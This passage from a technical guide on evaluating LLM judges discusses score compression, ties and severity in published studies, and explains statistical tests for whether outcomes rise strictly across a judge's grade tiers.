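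The end of the scale can also cut scores off. If five answers deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a 5-point scale, a lenient judge that adds 2 points to each would need to give 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but it can only give 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The three best answers tie, so the scores can't be used to pick the best one.

### Severity, ceilings and avoidance of extremes

A crowded histogram can come from several grading habits, some more harmful than others. A judge may grade everything lower than the human standard (severity) or higher (leniency). In a ceiling effect, many items get the top grade, so the grades can't separate the best items from the good ones. Human raters are also known to avoid extremes, pulling low grades up and high grades down.

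| Habit | Grades for answers that deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Pairs that now tie |
|---|---|---|
| One grade too severe | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 and 2 |
| One grade too lenient, with a ceiling | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Avoiding extremes | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 1 and 2, 4 and 5 |

Severity does the least harm to the order of the grades. Adding one to every grade the severe judge gives would correct the grades of all but the worst answers. But if a judge gives the same grade to answers that deserve a 4 and answers that deserve a 5, no such correction can separate them.

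Each of 70 mathematics problems had nine solutions written by language models, four correct and five wrong according to human checkers. The two GPT-OSS judges used much of the 1-to-10 scale, while the scores of two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, a ceiling effect that was stronger in the larger one. Yet when Son and colleagues compared correct solutions with wrong ones, counting a tie as half right, the larger Qwen3 judge ordered 69.5% of pairs correctly, against 69.0% and 71.4% for the GPT-OSS judges. Averaging 64 gradings may have helped, since solutions that get mostly 9s and 10s can still have different averages. The ceiling effect seems to have done more harm when picking the single best solution. The solution that the larger Qwen3 judge scored highest was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% and 72.1% for the GPT-OSS judges, though with only 70 problems some of that difference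 could be chance.

GPT-5 tended to avoid the extremes of the scale in a clinical study by Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). Older people had drawn a clock face showing ten past eleven, a common test for cognitive impairment, and human raters had graded the drawings from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave several models the rubric and 597 of the drawings, about 100 for each grade. GPT-5 was within one grade of the human raters on 92% of drawings, but it matched them on only 35% of the drawings they had graded 0 and 22% of those they had graded 5. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings graded 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 graded 5.

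Any imprecise grader would make some errors toward the middle, because a mistake about a true 0 can only be too high and a mistake about a true 5 can only be too low. An image model trained on the human raters' grades made such errors on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Only the difference of about eight percentage points is good evidence that GPT-5 underuses the extremes for reasons other than imprecision.

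GPT-5 also separates adjacent grades better at the bottom of the clock scale than at the top. It gave a 0 to about 34 of the 97 true 0s but to only two of the true 1s, so its 0s are rare but informative. It gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 true 5s and to 26 of the 100 true 4s. On these figures, a 5 from GPT-5 doesn't help distinguish a true 4 from a true 5, so the problem at the top is a loss of order as well as compression. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues take the 26 as a sign that GPT-5 can give a 5 but withholds it when it is deserved. However, a judge that only withheld 5s would still give more of them to true 5s than to true 4s.

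### Count ties fairly

Ties make accuracy awkward to report. Counting them as errors punishes a judge for caution, while leaving them out rewards a judge that commits itself only on the easiest pairs. Lyu and Thompson solve this with two numbers. They take every pair of answers that the human ratings put in a definite order, and give the judge 1 point for the same order, 0 for the reverse order and half a point for a tie, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. The mean is the tie-aware accuracy. Coverage is the share of those pairs that the judge puts in some order, right or wrong. The two are connected:

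tie-aware accuracy = 0.5 + coverage × (accuracy on the pairs the judge orders − 0.5).

The same calculation works with any outcome. The 2,000 programs form 975,351 pairs in which one program passes the hidden tests and the other fails. The passing program has the higher grade in 40% of these pairs, the lower grade in 29%, and the same grade in 31%. Coverage is 69%, accuracy on the ordered pairs is 58%, and tie-aware accuracy is 0.55. Tie-aware accuracy is not much better than chance, even though the pass rate is twice as high in the top tier as in the bottom one, because few programs are in the bottom tiers and so few pairs reflect that difference.

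*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found even more ties in a study of 12 judges. Each judge separately graded two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher grade. Lenient agreement also counts ties as correct, so the difference between the two is the tie rate. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B had the lowest tie rate, 42.5%, with strict agreement of 50.1% and lenient agreement of 92.6%. InternLM2.5 20B had the highest, 69.0%, with strict agreement of 16.9% and lenient agreement of 85.9%.

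The judges also graded on a 1-to-10 scale, which helps to show what the ties were hiding.

| Judge and scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 0.71 |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 0.75 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 0.51 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 0.51 |

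With ten grades, InternLM tied half as often and its strict agreement doubled, but it also put more than twice as many pairs in the wrong order. Its tie-aware accuracy stayed at 0.51, so its grades contained almost no information about GPT-4's preferences even before the change. Llama's ties had hidden some information, since it put most of the newly separated pairs in the right order. A lower tie rate is therefore useful only if the judge can tell the answers apart.

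Many of these ties occurred because scores were crowded near the top of the scale. On the 1-to-10 scale, Qwen2.5 70B and the larger Selene judge gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8. The judges were also noisy. When each graded the same response ten times, the most consistent judge gave its most common score in 70% to 80% of runs, and some did so in only 40% to 50%. As in the wobbling judge example, errors of this size matter much more when scores are close together. The accuracy figures call for some caution because GPT-4's preferences are a weak kind of outcome, but the tie rates don't depend on those preferences.

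### Essays and regression to the mean

The largest figures for compression come from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 judges graded each of 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for Brazil's national ENEM exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting any data.

One of those hypotheses was that judges differ in severity, and they did. Compared with the human scores, their average grades ranged from 30 points too generous (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points too harsh (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Their correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, so comparing correlations would not have revealed the differences in severity. On four sets of English essays, the most and least severe judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, while the two trained human raters of each set differed by about 1%.

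Severity this large makes a pass mark unreliable. With the mark at 600 points, 56% of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under those of Amazon's Nova Lite. Using 100 human-graded essays to correct Nova Lite's average score cut this to 10%. But another 16% then passed under Nova Lite's scores and failed under the human ones, because correcting for severity doesn't fix disagreements about which essays are better.

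The judges also appeared to use a narrower range of scores than the human graders. They averaged 62 points above the human score on the fifth of essays that humans scored lowest, and 216 points below it on the fifth that humans scored highest. Sunkavalli did not register this analysis in advance, and warns that regression to the mean inflates the figures. An essay can land in the top fifth because its human grader was generous, or in the bottom fifth because the grader was harsh. Even a judge that measured quality perfectly would therefore score the top fifth lower than the humans did and the bottom fifth higher, and would appear to avoid extreme scores.

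One can estimate how much of the pattern this could produce. Let R be the reliability of the human scores, the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. For a judge whose only fault is a constant severity, the gap between judge and human should change with the human score like this:

change in (judge − human) = −(1 − R) × change in human score.

The human scores have an SD of about 180 points. If they follow a bell curve, the averages of the strongest and weakest fifths are about 2.8 SDs, or 504 points, apart. Over that distance, the judges' gap changed by 62 + 216 = 278 points. The Brazilian essays have only one human score each, so nobody can calculate R directly. But in the English sets, the correlation between the two trained raters ranged from 0.62 to 0.77, and a correlation between two similar raters is an estimate of R. With those values, regression to the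 mean alone would produce a change of 116 to 192 points, or 42% to 69% of the 278-point change.

It could even produce all of it if R were about 0.45, and the data don't exclude this. A judge's correlation with noisy scores can't exceed √R, but the highest correlation here was 0.56, which requires only that R be at least 0.31. It is safest to treat +62 and −216 as upper limits.

The English essays allow a better test because they have two human scores. Sunkavalli used the first rater's scores to sort the essays by quality and the second rater's scores to measure how far off the judges were. Any luck in the first score then affects only the sorting. On two of the four sets, all 11 remaining judges still became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays improved, with a median change of 0.72 points on a range of 5 in one set and 3.28 points on a range of 12 in the other. The third set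 showed no compression, and on the fourth, which consists of long narratives, the pattern was reversed. Compression is therefore real for some kinds of essay but not all, so a user has to check for it.

In a second essay study, the judges both compressed the scale and graded severely. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five judges with trained human raters on 258 essays by learners of English, graded from 1 to 5 on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models, and two were versions of Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted grades and writes no text. In the human labels, 36.3% of grades were 4s or 5s, but no judge gave those grades more than 4.2% of the time. The labels exaggerate the difference somewhat because each is the average of two ratings, with halves rounded up. Individual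 raters gave 4s and 5s 25.4% of the time.

The slopes of these judges' grades on the human labels ran from 0.29 to 0.44, and the slope of one human rater's grades on the other's was 0.50. A perfect judge's slope would be higher than 0.50 because the judges were compared with the average of two ratings, which is less noisy than one. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.50, the average of two has a reliability of 2 × 0.50 / 1.50, or about 0.67, which is roughly the slope a perfect judge would get. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 suggests that a full grade of real improvement raised their grades by about 0.4 to 0.7. Regression to the mean therefore explains part of the flat slopes here too, but considerable compression remains.

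Most of the error was in the overall level of the grades. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one grade to every score, Gemini's exact agreement with the labels rose from 29.8% to 59.6%, above the 51.4% agreement between the two human raters. The slopes barely changed, since adding a constant doesn't stretch a scale. One version of Jev matched the exact label only 13.4% of the time, but its rank correlation with the human average was 0.481, close to the 0.483 between the two raters.

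### Possible causes

One likely cause is that human raters work to a standard that the rubric doesn't state. The raters of the learners' essays were trained on essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, and may have given a 4 to work that was good for a learner. The judges saw only the rubric, which described a 5 as "native-like facility". Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar effect with chatbot replies. They asked how interesting the replies were in two collections of dialogues, using the same wording for both. In one, human raters gave the top grade 59.4% of the time, and four judges were 0.73 to 1.03 grades too low on average. In the other, human raters gave it 34.7% of the time, and the judges were at most 0.31 grades too low on average. The judges may have applied one standard to both collections while the human raters adjusted theirs to each.

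If so, showing the judge some graded examples should help, and in the clock study it did. With five examples of each grade in the prompt, GPT-5 recognized 52% of the true 5s, up from 22%. The gain on true 0s was smaller, from 35% to 41%. Medical caution doesn't seem to explain why GPT-5 avoids extreme grades, because it recognized just 5% of the true 5s when the researchers removed the clinical language from the prompt. They suggest that models learn from human feedback during training to avoid extremes, but they did not test this.

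Another possible cause is that the judge sees one answer at a time. Girrbach and colleagues argue that most responses look strong when there is nothing to compare them with, so judges become generous. This explanation fits chatbot answers better than essays, which most judges graded too harshly.

Compression isn't inevitable. Decider, another model that returns a probability for each grade, gave 4s or 5s to about 11% of the learners' essays. One version matched the labels 51.0% of the time without any correction. Decider's training data included human ratings of chatbot answers, but Rao and Callison-Burch say its success on the essays remains unexplained.

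### Thirty-three judges and the people who do the work

Lyu and Thompson examined ordering, ties and severity together for 33 judge set-ups from six model families. They compared the set-ups with 4,501 ratings from a survey in which American workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The scale ran from 1 (needs complete rework) to 9 (superior quality without edits), with 7 as the pass mark. Many of the set-ups differ only in the prompt, the number of graded examples or the amount of extra training, so they are not 33 independent models.

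For answers to the same task, the judges' median tie-aware accuracy was 0.631, modestly above chance. The best judge with nearly complete data, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on workers' ratings, reached 0.658. It ordered 91.2% of the pairs and was right on about 67% of those.

A much simpler method nearly equalled it. The researchers fitted a statistical formula to 36,649 other ratings, using only how often each word appeared in the answer and giving more weight to rarer words. Even without the task, the formula had a tie-aware accuracy of 0.643, better than the median judge. This doesn't mean that the judges were just counting words. The formula had the advantage of being fitted to thousands of workers' ratings, while most of the judges had been given few or none. It may also have learned to recognize which model wrote an answer, because the answers used for fitting and testing came from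 the same 47 model versions. Still, researchers should check that a judge beats a baseline like this before claiming that it understands quality.

Measuring coverage showed that Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest judge. It gave nearly every answer an 8, so it ordered only 5.1% of the pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs was a respectable 63.1%, but its tie-aware accuracy was only 0.5 + 0.051 × 0.131, or 0.507.

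Twenty-nine of the 33 judges scored answers lower than the workers did on average, and the median judge was 1.18 points too low. Claude Opus 4.7 was 3.23 points too low and accepted only 3.0% of answers, while Llama's 8s led it to accept 97.9%. The workers accepted 61.1%. How severely a judge scored had little to do with how well it ordered the answers. Opus and a trained Qwen judge that graded answers one at a time had nearly the same tie-aware accuracy (0.595 and 0.596), but their average scores were 4.4 points apart and the Qwen judge accepted about 90% of answers.

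Only one worker rated each answer, which limits how well any judge could do. If workers would often disagree about which of two answers is better, even a perfect judge would score well below 1.0. We can't tell from the study where that limit lies, so 0.658 might be mediocre or fairly close to the best possible. Random disagreement among workers wouldn't explain the severity, however, because it should average out over thousands of ratings.

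In one case, a judge used more of the scale but became worse at comparing the quality of answers across tasks. When the trained Qwen judge saw about five answers to a task together, along with some graded examples, its coverage rose from 51.0% to 91.2% and its tie-aware accuracy from 0.596 to 0.658. But the correlation between its average score for each task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. Lyu and Thompson found that its scores had become close to a ranking within each group of answers, which can't show whether one group is better than another. The correlation also fell in a test on separate tasks and workers, with criteria fixed in advance, but four other models showed no clear decline after the same change.

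## Test the spreads between tiers

An outcome profile comes from a limited number of answers, so part of every spread in it is luck. A significance test calculates how often luck alone would produce a spread at least as large as the observed one. Testing the top-minus-bottom spread can support only the weakest claim about order, while the strongest claim requires testing every adjacent spread.

### The two ends and the four steps

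If somebody repeated the exercise with 2,000 new prompts, each tier's pass rate would come out slightly different. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of such differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. A pass rate p from n answers has

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the difference between two separate tiers has

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The standard errors (SEs) of the pass rates are 5.9 points for grade 1 and 2.0 points for grade 5, so the 30-point spread between them has an SE of 6.2 points. Dividing the spread by its SE gives z = 4.8. If the two grades were equally good, z would exceed 1.645 in 5% of repetitions and would reach 4.8 in fewer than one in a million.

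| Spread | Size | SE | z | Chance of a z this high if the true spread is zero | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 to 5 | +30 | 6.2 | 4.8 | under 0.001 | +19.7 to +40.3 |
| Grade 1 to 2 | +10 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.083 | −1.9 to +21.9 |
| Grade 2 to 3 | +15 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.001 | +6.7 to +23.3 |
| Grade 3 to 4 | +7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.017 | +1.6 to +12.4 |
| Grade 4 to 5 | −2 | 2.6 | −0.8 | 0.78 | −6.2 to +2.2 |

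The fifth column is the one-sided p-value. A spread passes the usual test when its p-value is below 0.05, which happens exactly when the whole 90% interval is above zero.

The spread between the top and bottom grades passes easily, but only two of the four steps between adjacent grades pass. The judge's grades therefore help predict which programs work, but their strict order remains unproven. The doubtful step from 4 to 5 matters most in practice, because 1,500 of the 2,000 programs have one of those grades. The top-minus-bottom test uses only the 660 programs with the highest or lowest grade, so the results of the other 1,340 can't affect it.

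### One test for the whole profile

Patton and Timmermann combine all the steps in a single test. Write Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the true adjacent spreads. The null hypothesis, which the data must overturn, is that no step rises:

every Δ ≤ 0.

The alternative is that every step rises, which is the same as saying that the smallest one does:

min Δ > 0.

The test statistic is therefore the smallest observed step. The version they recommend first divides each step by its standard error, so that noisy and precise steps can be compared on the same scale.

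No standard table gives the distribution of such a minimum, so they estimate it with a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the data themselves. For stocks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw months at random from the record, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the old one. Each month brings along the returns of all the groups. Months come in blocks of consecutive months, ten long on average, in case one month's returns are related to the next.
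2. Compute the steps in the new record and subtract the steps in the real one. The resampled profile is then flat on average, as it would be if the score were useless.
3. Record the smallest step.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the smallest step exceeds the smallest step in the real data.

For the 2,000 programs, the smallest step is −0.8 SEs. If the true profile were flat, the smallest step would be at least that high about 30% of the time, so this test doesn't establish an order either.

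Patton and Timmermann add two statistics that help explain such a failure, Up (the sum of all the rises) and Down (the sum of all the falls). They compare each with what a flat profile would produce. For the programs, Up is 32 points and Down is 2. If the profile were flat, chance alone would make Up and Down about 7 points each on average with tiers of these sizes. So there is good evidence that the profile rises somewhere, but no evidence that it falls anywhere.

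Their results for American stocks and Treasury bills show how much a test of only the top and bottom groups can differ from a test of the whole profile.

| Sorted by | Period | z of the spread between the ends | p-value for the whole profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book value relative to price | 1963–2006 | 2.5 | under 0.001 |
| Return over the past 12 months | 1963–2006 | 5.7 | 0.29 |
| Return over the past month | 1963–2006 | −2.4 | 0.26 |
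| Maturity of Treasury bills | 1964–2001 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| Beta (sensitivity to the market) | 1963–2001 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

(Stocks that did well in the past month tend to do worse in the next, so for that row both tests look for a falling profile.)

The sort by twelve-month return has by far the strongest spread, but it fails the test for ordering. The order may still be right. When Patton and Timmermann used the longest record available, going back to the 1920s, the average return rose at every step and the p-value dropped to 0.002.

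Sorting by beta gives the opposite result. Average returns barely differ between the two ends, but the test for the whole profile is significant. This is surprising because the average return fell at five of the nine steps.

### Why that test can confirm too much

*Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns* (Romano and Wolf, 2013) gives the example of five groups with true expected returns of 1.0, 1.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6. The top group earns 0.6 more than the bottom one, so with enough data a test comparing the two will be significant, even though the third group earns 0.4 less than the second.

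But that profile also fits neither of Patton and Timmermann's hypotheses, since some of its steps rise and one falls. They exclude all such mixed profiles by assuming that the profile either rises at every step or never rises, and they test only which of the two is true.

The assumption makes the test too easy to pass. If five tiers of equal size are equally good, their observed pass rates will be in rising order by chance only once in 120 times. A test that starts from a flat profile and allows 5% false alarms must therefore accept some profiles with small falls, as well as those that rise throughout. For the ten beta groups, the test accepted a profile with five falls.

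The test is most likely to wrongly confirm strict order when the profile rises steeply everywhere except for one flat step. Suppose there are ten steps with independent errors. If all ten were flat, the smallest estimate would usually be well below zero, so the test only requires each estimate to be above −0.65 SEs. If nine steps rise steeply, those nine pass, and the test wrongly confirms strict order whenever the flat one also passes, which happens 74% of the time. In Romano and Wolf's simulations, the rate of false confirmation reached about 70%.

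In general, this worst-case rate is 0.05^(1/N) for N independent steps, or 47% for the four steps of a five-grade judge. The rate is higher in practice because neighbouring steps share a tier. If the programs graded 3 happen to do well, the step from 2 to 3 looks larger and the step from 3 to 4 looks smaller. When the profile is flat, these opposite errors make the smallest step smaller, which lowers the threshold further.

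We would expect a judge that can't tell good answers from excellent ones to show a flat step near the top. The test would be most useful for detecting that step, but it is also least reliable there.

### The safe rule

Romano and Wolf recommend testing every adjacent spread on its own with an ordinary one-sided test, and concluding that the profile is strictly ordered only if all the spreads pass. In large samples, every z must exceed 1.645. The programs fail because the first step has a z of 1.4 and the last has a z of −0.8.

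This rule doesn't need a stricter threshold, even though it runs four tests at once. If the profile isn't strictly ordered, at least one step doesn't rise. The rule can confirm strict order by mistake only if that step passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other steps to pass too can't make the mistake more likely.

However, the safe rule often fails to confirm an order that really exists. Romano and Wolf applied both tests to American stocks sorted into fifths by their return over the past month, using data from 1927 to 2010. The average returns were in perfect order for small, medium and large companies. The smallest step between neighboring fifths was 2.02 SEs for small companies, 1.33 for medium ones and 0.10 for large ones. Patton and Timmermann's test confirmed the order for small and medium companies, while the safe rule confirmed it only for small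 ones. The safe rule requires the observed averages to be in perfect order, but as these results show, that is far from enough to confirm the order.

Romano and Wolf still prefer Patton and Timmermann's test when there is good reason to believe that a profile is either strictly rising or never rising, because it detects a real order more often. It is hard to think of such a reason for an AI judge, which may well rank bad answers correctly but good ones at random.

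### Find out which steps hold

A single result for the whole profile is of limited help in deciding which grades to trust. *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity* (Zhao and Kaplan, 2025) gives a method for making claims about individual steps while limiting the chance of even one false claim to 5%.

This requires a stricter threshold, because each flat step has its own chance of looking like a rise. With four steps, dividing the 5% equally among them gives a threshold of z = 2.24. Zhao and Kaplan instead simulate the largest z that chance would produce, accounting for correlations between steps, but this made almost no difference in their examples.

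For the programs, only the step from 2 to 3 passes, with a z of 3.0. Once a step has passed, Holm's refinement divides the 5% among only the remaining steps, which lowers the threshold to 2.13. The step from 3 to 4 still just misses it, with a z of 2.12. We can be confident that programs graded 3 are better than those graded 2, and 4s are very likely better than 3s.

If all four steps had a z of 2.0, the safe rule would confirm that every step rises, yet Zhao and Kaplan's method wouldn't confirm a single one. Both results are correct because the methods make different claims. The safe rule makes one claim, that all four steps rise, and if any step is actually flat, that step would have to pass the threshold by chance for the rule to make the claim wrongly. Zhao and Kaplan's method could make up to four separate claims, any of which could be wrong, so its threshold is higher.

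The reverse happens more often, as in Zhao and Kaplan's data on education and pay from 29,501 Americans. Average log weekly income rose at every step up in schooling except from 10 years to 11, where it fell slightly. That one fall stops the safe rule from confirming strict order, but the separate tests confirmed three of the six steps (11 years to 12, 12 to 13, and 14 to 16). The steps in a judge's profile should also be tested separately, since a user with a pass mark between 2 and 3 doesn't need to know whether 5s are better than 4s.

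### Tests of weaker claims

Some popular tests seem to establish order but actually test a weaker claim. The null hypothesis of Wolak's 1989 test is that no step falls, and the test rejects this only if the data contain strong evidence of a fall. R Documentation's *Testing inequality constraints in linear econometric models* describes a free implementation. The test compares the observed profile with the nearest one that never falls. For the programs, the nearest such profile gives grades 4 and 5 the same pass rate of 61.2%. This changes the observed rates so little that the test doesn't come close to rejecting.

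Failing to reject Wolak's null isn't evidence of order, because a flat profile also satisfies it, and almost any profile will pass the test if the data are noisy enough. Patton and Timmermann found that the test didn't reject order for any of eight ways of sorting stocks into tenths, including dividend yield, for which even the top and bottom groups didn't differ significantly. Checking by eye whether a rising line fits between the error bars on a chart has the same weakness. Zhao and Kaplan point out that such a line can fit even when every estimate is lower than the one before.

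*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on four language models, which graded 1,000 economics papers from 100 ranked journals on a six-point scale. The test didn't reject the null hypothesis that the average grade never rises as one moves down the ranking for any of the models. That includes LLaMA 3.3 70B, whose grades averaged 5.72 out of 6 and responded least to journal rank. A separate test found that all four models' grades were related to rank, but neither result establishes that the average grade drops at every step down the ranking. The study also reports the average grade for each level of journal rank, whereas an outcome profile gives the average outcome for each grade.

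Wolak's test is informative when it does reject. Longer Treasury bills are supposed to earn more than shorter ones, and over the period 1964–2001 eleven-month bills did earn significantly more than two-month bills. But nine-month bills earned more than ten-month bills, and Wolak's test rejected the theory with a p-value of 0.04. Patton and Timmermann suggest running it together with their own test. If theirs finds order and Wolak's finds no violation, the support for order is strong, and the reverse is strong evidence against order. If neither rejects its null, as with the programs, the data may simply be too few. (The objection to their test still applies, so the safe rule is a better partner for Wolak's.)

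Trend tests check whether outcomes tend to rise with the grade. One of the best known is the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. *Jonckheere-Terpstra test for nonclassical error versus log-sensitivity relationship* (2016) describes it as taking every pair of groups, counting how often a member of the higher group has a higher outcome than a member of the lower one, and adding up the counts. For the programs, z is about 4.2, which is strong evidence against the null hypothesis of no trend.

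According to *JavaNPST* (2015), a guide to a software library, the alternative hypothesis of this test is θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θₖ, where each θ is the typical value in one group. The "≤" signs allow adjacent groups to have equal values, so the alternative doesn't require every step to rise. A significant result also doesn't prove that no step falls, because large rises elsewhere can outweigh a fall. *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* (2024) warns that the Mann–Kendall test, a related test for sequences over time, can likewise reject the null when the sequence has no monotone trend.

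### Resample prompts instead of months

For the tests for stocks to fit a judge's grades, the bootstrap has to draw prompts instead of months. Patton and Timmermann keep each month's returns together because all stocks share the ups and downs of a month. Likewise, all the answers to one prompt share its difficulty, so they have to stay together in each new sample. Prompts have no order in time, so there is no need to draw them in blocks.

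Treating related answers as independent can make the SEs far too small. Miller calculated SEs with and without this assumption, using real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct SE was about three times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, has four proposals for each of 200 contexts, which gives six pairs to compare per context. Resampling whole contexts instead of single pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models.

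The effect depends on how many answers share a prompt and how similar their outcomes are. Suppose a tier has 600 answers, three to each of 200 prompts, and the outcomes of answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Under Miller's formula, the variance of the tier's mean is then twice what it would be if all the answers were independent, so the 600 answers estimate the mean only as precisely as 300 independent ones would.

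For the spread between two tiers, sharing prompts can also help. If both tiers contain answers to the same prompts, a sample with unusually hard prompts lowers both pass rates, and much of the error cancels in the difference. When the two rates have equal SEs and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the spread is half what it would be with separate prompts. Resampling whole prompts takes account of both effects:

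1. Draw as many prompts as there are in the data, with replacement, and take all the answers to each, with their grades and outcomes.
2. Compute the outcome profile and its adjacent spreads.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Count a step as passing if it is zero or negative in no more than 5% of the repetitions, and the profile as strictly ordered if every step passes.

If the aim is to choose between answers to the same prompt, step 2 should use the within-prompt spreads described earlier. The 2,000 programs each answer a different prompt, so the simple formulas are adequate for them.

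Testing very small tiers takes more care. In simulations by Zhao and Kaplan with ten observations per group, a procedure designed to have a 5% rate of false claims had a 7% rate with ordinary thresholds. Taking the threshold from a bootstrap of the z values lowered the rate to 4%. With 100 observations per group, the difference almost disappeared.

Existing software for testing stock returns may not accept a judge's data. R Documentation's *Testing the monotonic relationship in asset returns* describes a function that runs Patton and Timmermann's test on a table with one column for each group of stocks. Every group of stocks has a return in every month, but few prompts have an answer in every tier, so most cells in a judge's table would be empty.

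### Decide on the tiers and count the attempts

The tiers have to be fixed before anyone sees the outcomes. A judge's grades already define them, but with a reward model, someone has to choose how many bands to divide the scores into. Romano and Wolf warn that choosing the number from the same data used for the test would invalidate every test they discuss. Someone who tries four, five and six bands and reports only the division that came out in order has had three chances to get that order by luck.

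The number of groups can change the conclusion. *Characteristic-Sorted Portfolios* argues that this number should depend on the amount of data. It found that small companies earned significantly more than large ones, a result that did not show up with the conventional ten groups. For comparing the top and bottom groups, it recommends a number of groups that grows with the square root of the number of stocks, which in that application exceeded 200 in some years.

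For establishing strict order, fewer groups are better. Romano and Wolf simulated a profile that rose evenly, with 120 months of data. With ten steps, the safe rule confirmed the order slightly less than 5% of the time. With five steps, each twice as large, it did so almost every time. An order that holds over more steps is more convincing, but a plan with ten bands and too little data will probably establish nothing. (Merging grades after looking at the results raises problems of its own.)

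The test also needs a correction when a team tries several judges or rubrics. Suppose a team tests 20 rubrics, each with a flat step and a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one rubric passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to every comparison made, including those a user might prefer not to report.

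One of its corrections is Holm's method. Under the safe rule, a profile's p-value is the largest p-value among its steps, which is 0.78 for the programs. With 20 rubrics, one compares the lowest profile p-value with 0.05/20, the next lowest with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A simpler approach is to choose the rubric using half of the prompts and test it once on the other half.

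### How many answers it takes

Adjacent grades often differ by only a few points, and small differences require a lot of data. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. For an 80% chance with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of answers needed in each of two tiers is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Distinguishing a pass rate of 60% from one of 63% requires 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.233) / 0.03², or about 4,100 answers per grade. The one-sided test in the safe rule requires about 3,250. Halving the difference roughly quadruples these numbers.

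The total can be much larger because judges use some grades rarely. If only 3% of answers get a 1, as with the programs, collecting 4,100 answers with that grade would require grading about 137,000 randomly chosen answers.

Strict order is harder still to show, since every step has to pass. If each of four steps has 80% power and their errors are independent, all four pass only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. But adjacent steps share a tier, so their errors aren't independent. If that tier's result is high by chance, one step looks larger and the next looks smaller. With tiers of equal size, this lowers the chance that all four pass to about 34%.

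Giving each of the four steps 95% power is enough for an 80% chance of confirming the whole profile, because the chance that at least one step fails is then at most four times 5%, or 20%. For steps like the one from 60% to 63%, this takes about 5,700 answers per grade with the one-sided tests of the safe rule. Miller recommends calculating this before running an evaluation, to find out whether it can answer the question.

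The 2,000 programs were too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points between the top two grades. If programs graded 5 were really three points better than those graded 4, a test on tiers of 600 and 900 programs would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The difference would have to be about 6.4 points for an 80% chance.

### When a step fails the test

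A step can fail the test because it is flat or because there are too few data, and the interval around the estimate helps distinguish the two. The first and last steps of the invented profile failed for different reasons.

The pass rate rose by 10 points from grade 1 to grade 2, with a 90% interval from −1.9 to +21.9. Most values in that range are sizeable improvements. The step failed the test mainly because the two tiers have only 60 and 140 programs. More data are worth collecting here. If the true difference is 10 points, about 280 programs in each tier would give an 80% chance of confirming it.

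The interval for the change from grade 4 to grade 5 runs from −6.2 to +2.2 points. This rules out a large advantage for grade 5, because if 5s were more than 2.2 points better than 4s, a result this poor would occur less than 5% of the time. But it doesn't prove that the two grades are equal, since programs with a 5 could still be six points worse.

To claim that two grades are practically equal, one has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. If a company decides that differences of up to three points don't matter, the interval has to lie between −3 and +3, and this one extends below −3. If the two grades really have the same pass rate, around 60%, it takes about 4,600 answers per grade to have an 80% chance of showing that they are practically equal. Showing this therefore takes about as many answers as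 showing that two grades differ by three points.

Some decisions don't require proof that the two tiers are equal. Suppose the company would pay more for programs graded 5 only if they had an advantage of at least three points over programs graded 4. The upper end of the interval is +2.2, so the existing data are enough to decide against paying more. To find out whether shipping 5s is actually worse than shipping 4s, the company needs more programs from those two tiers.

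## What tests against real outcomes have found

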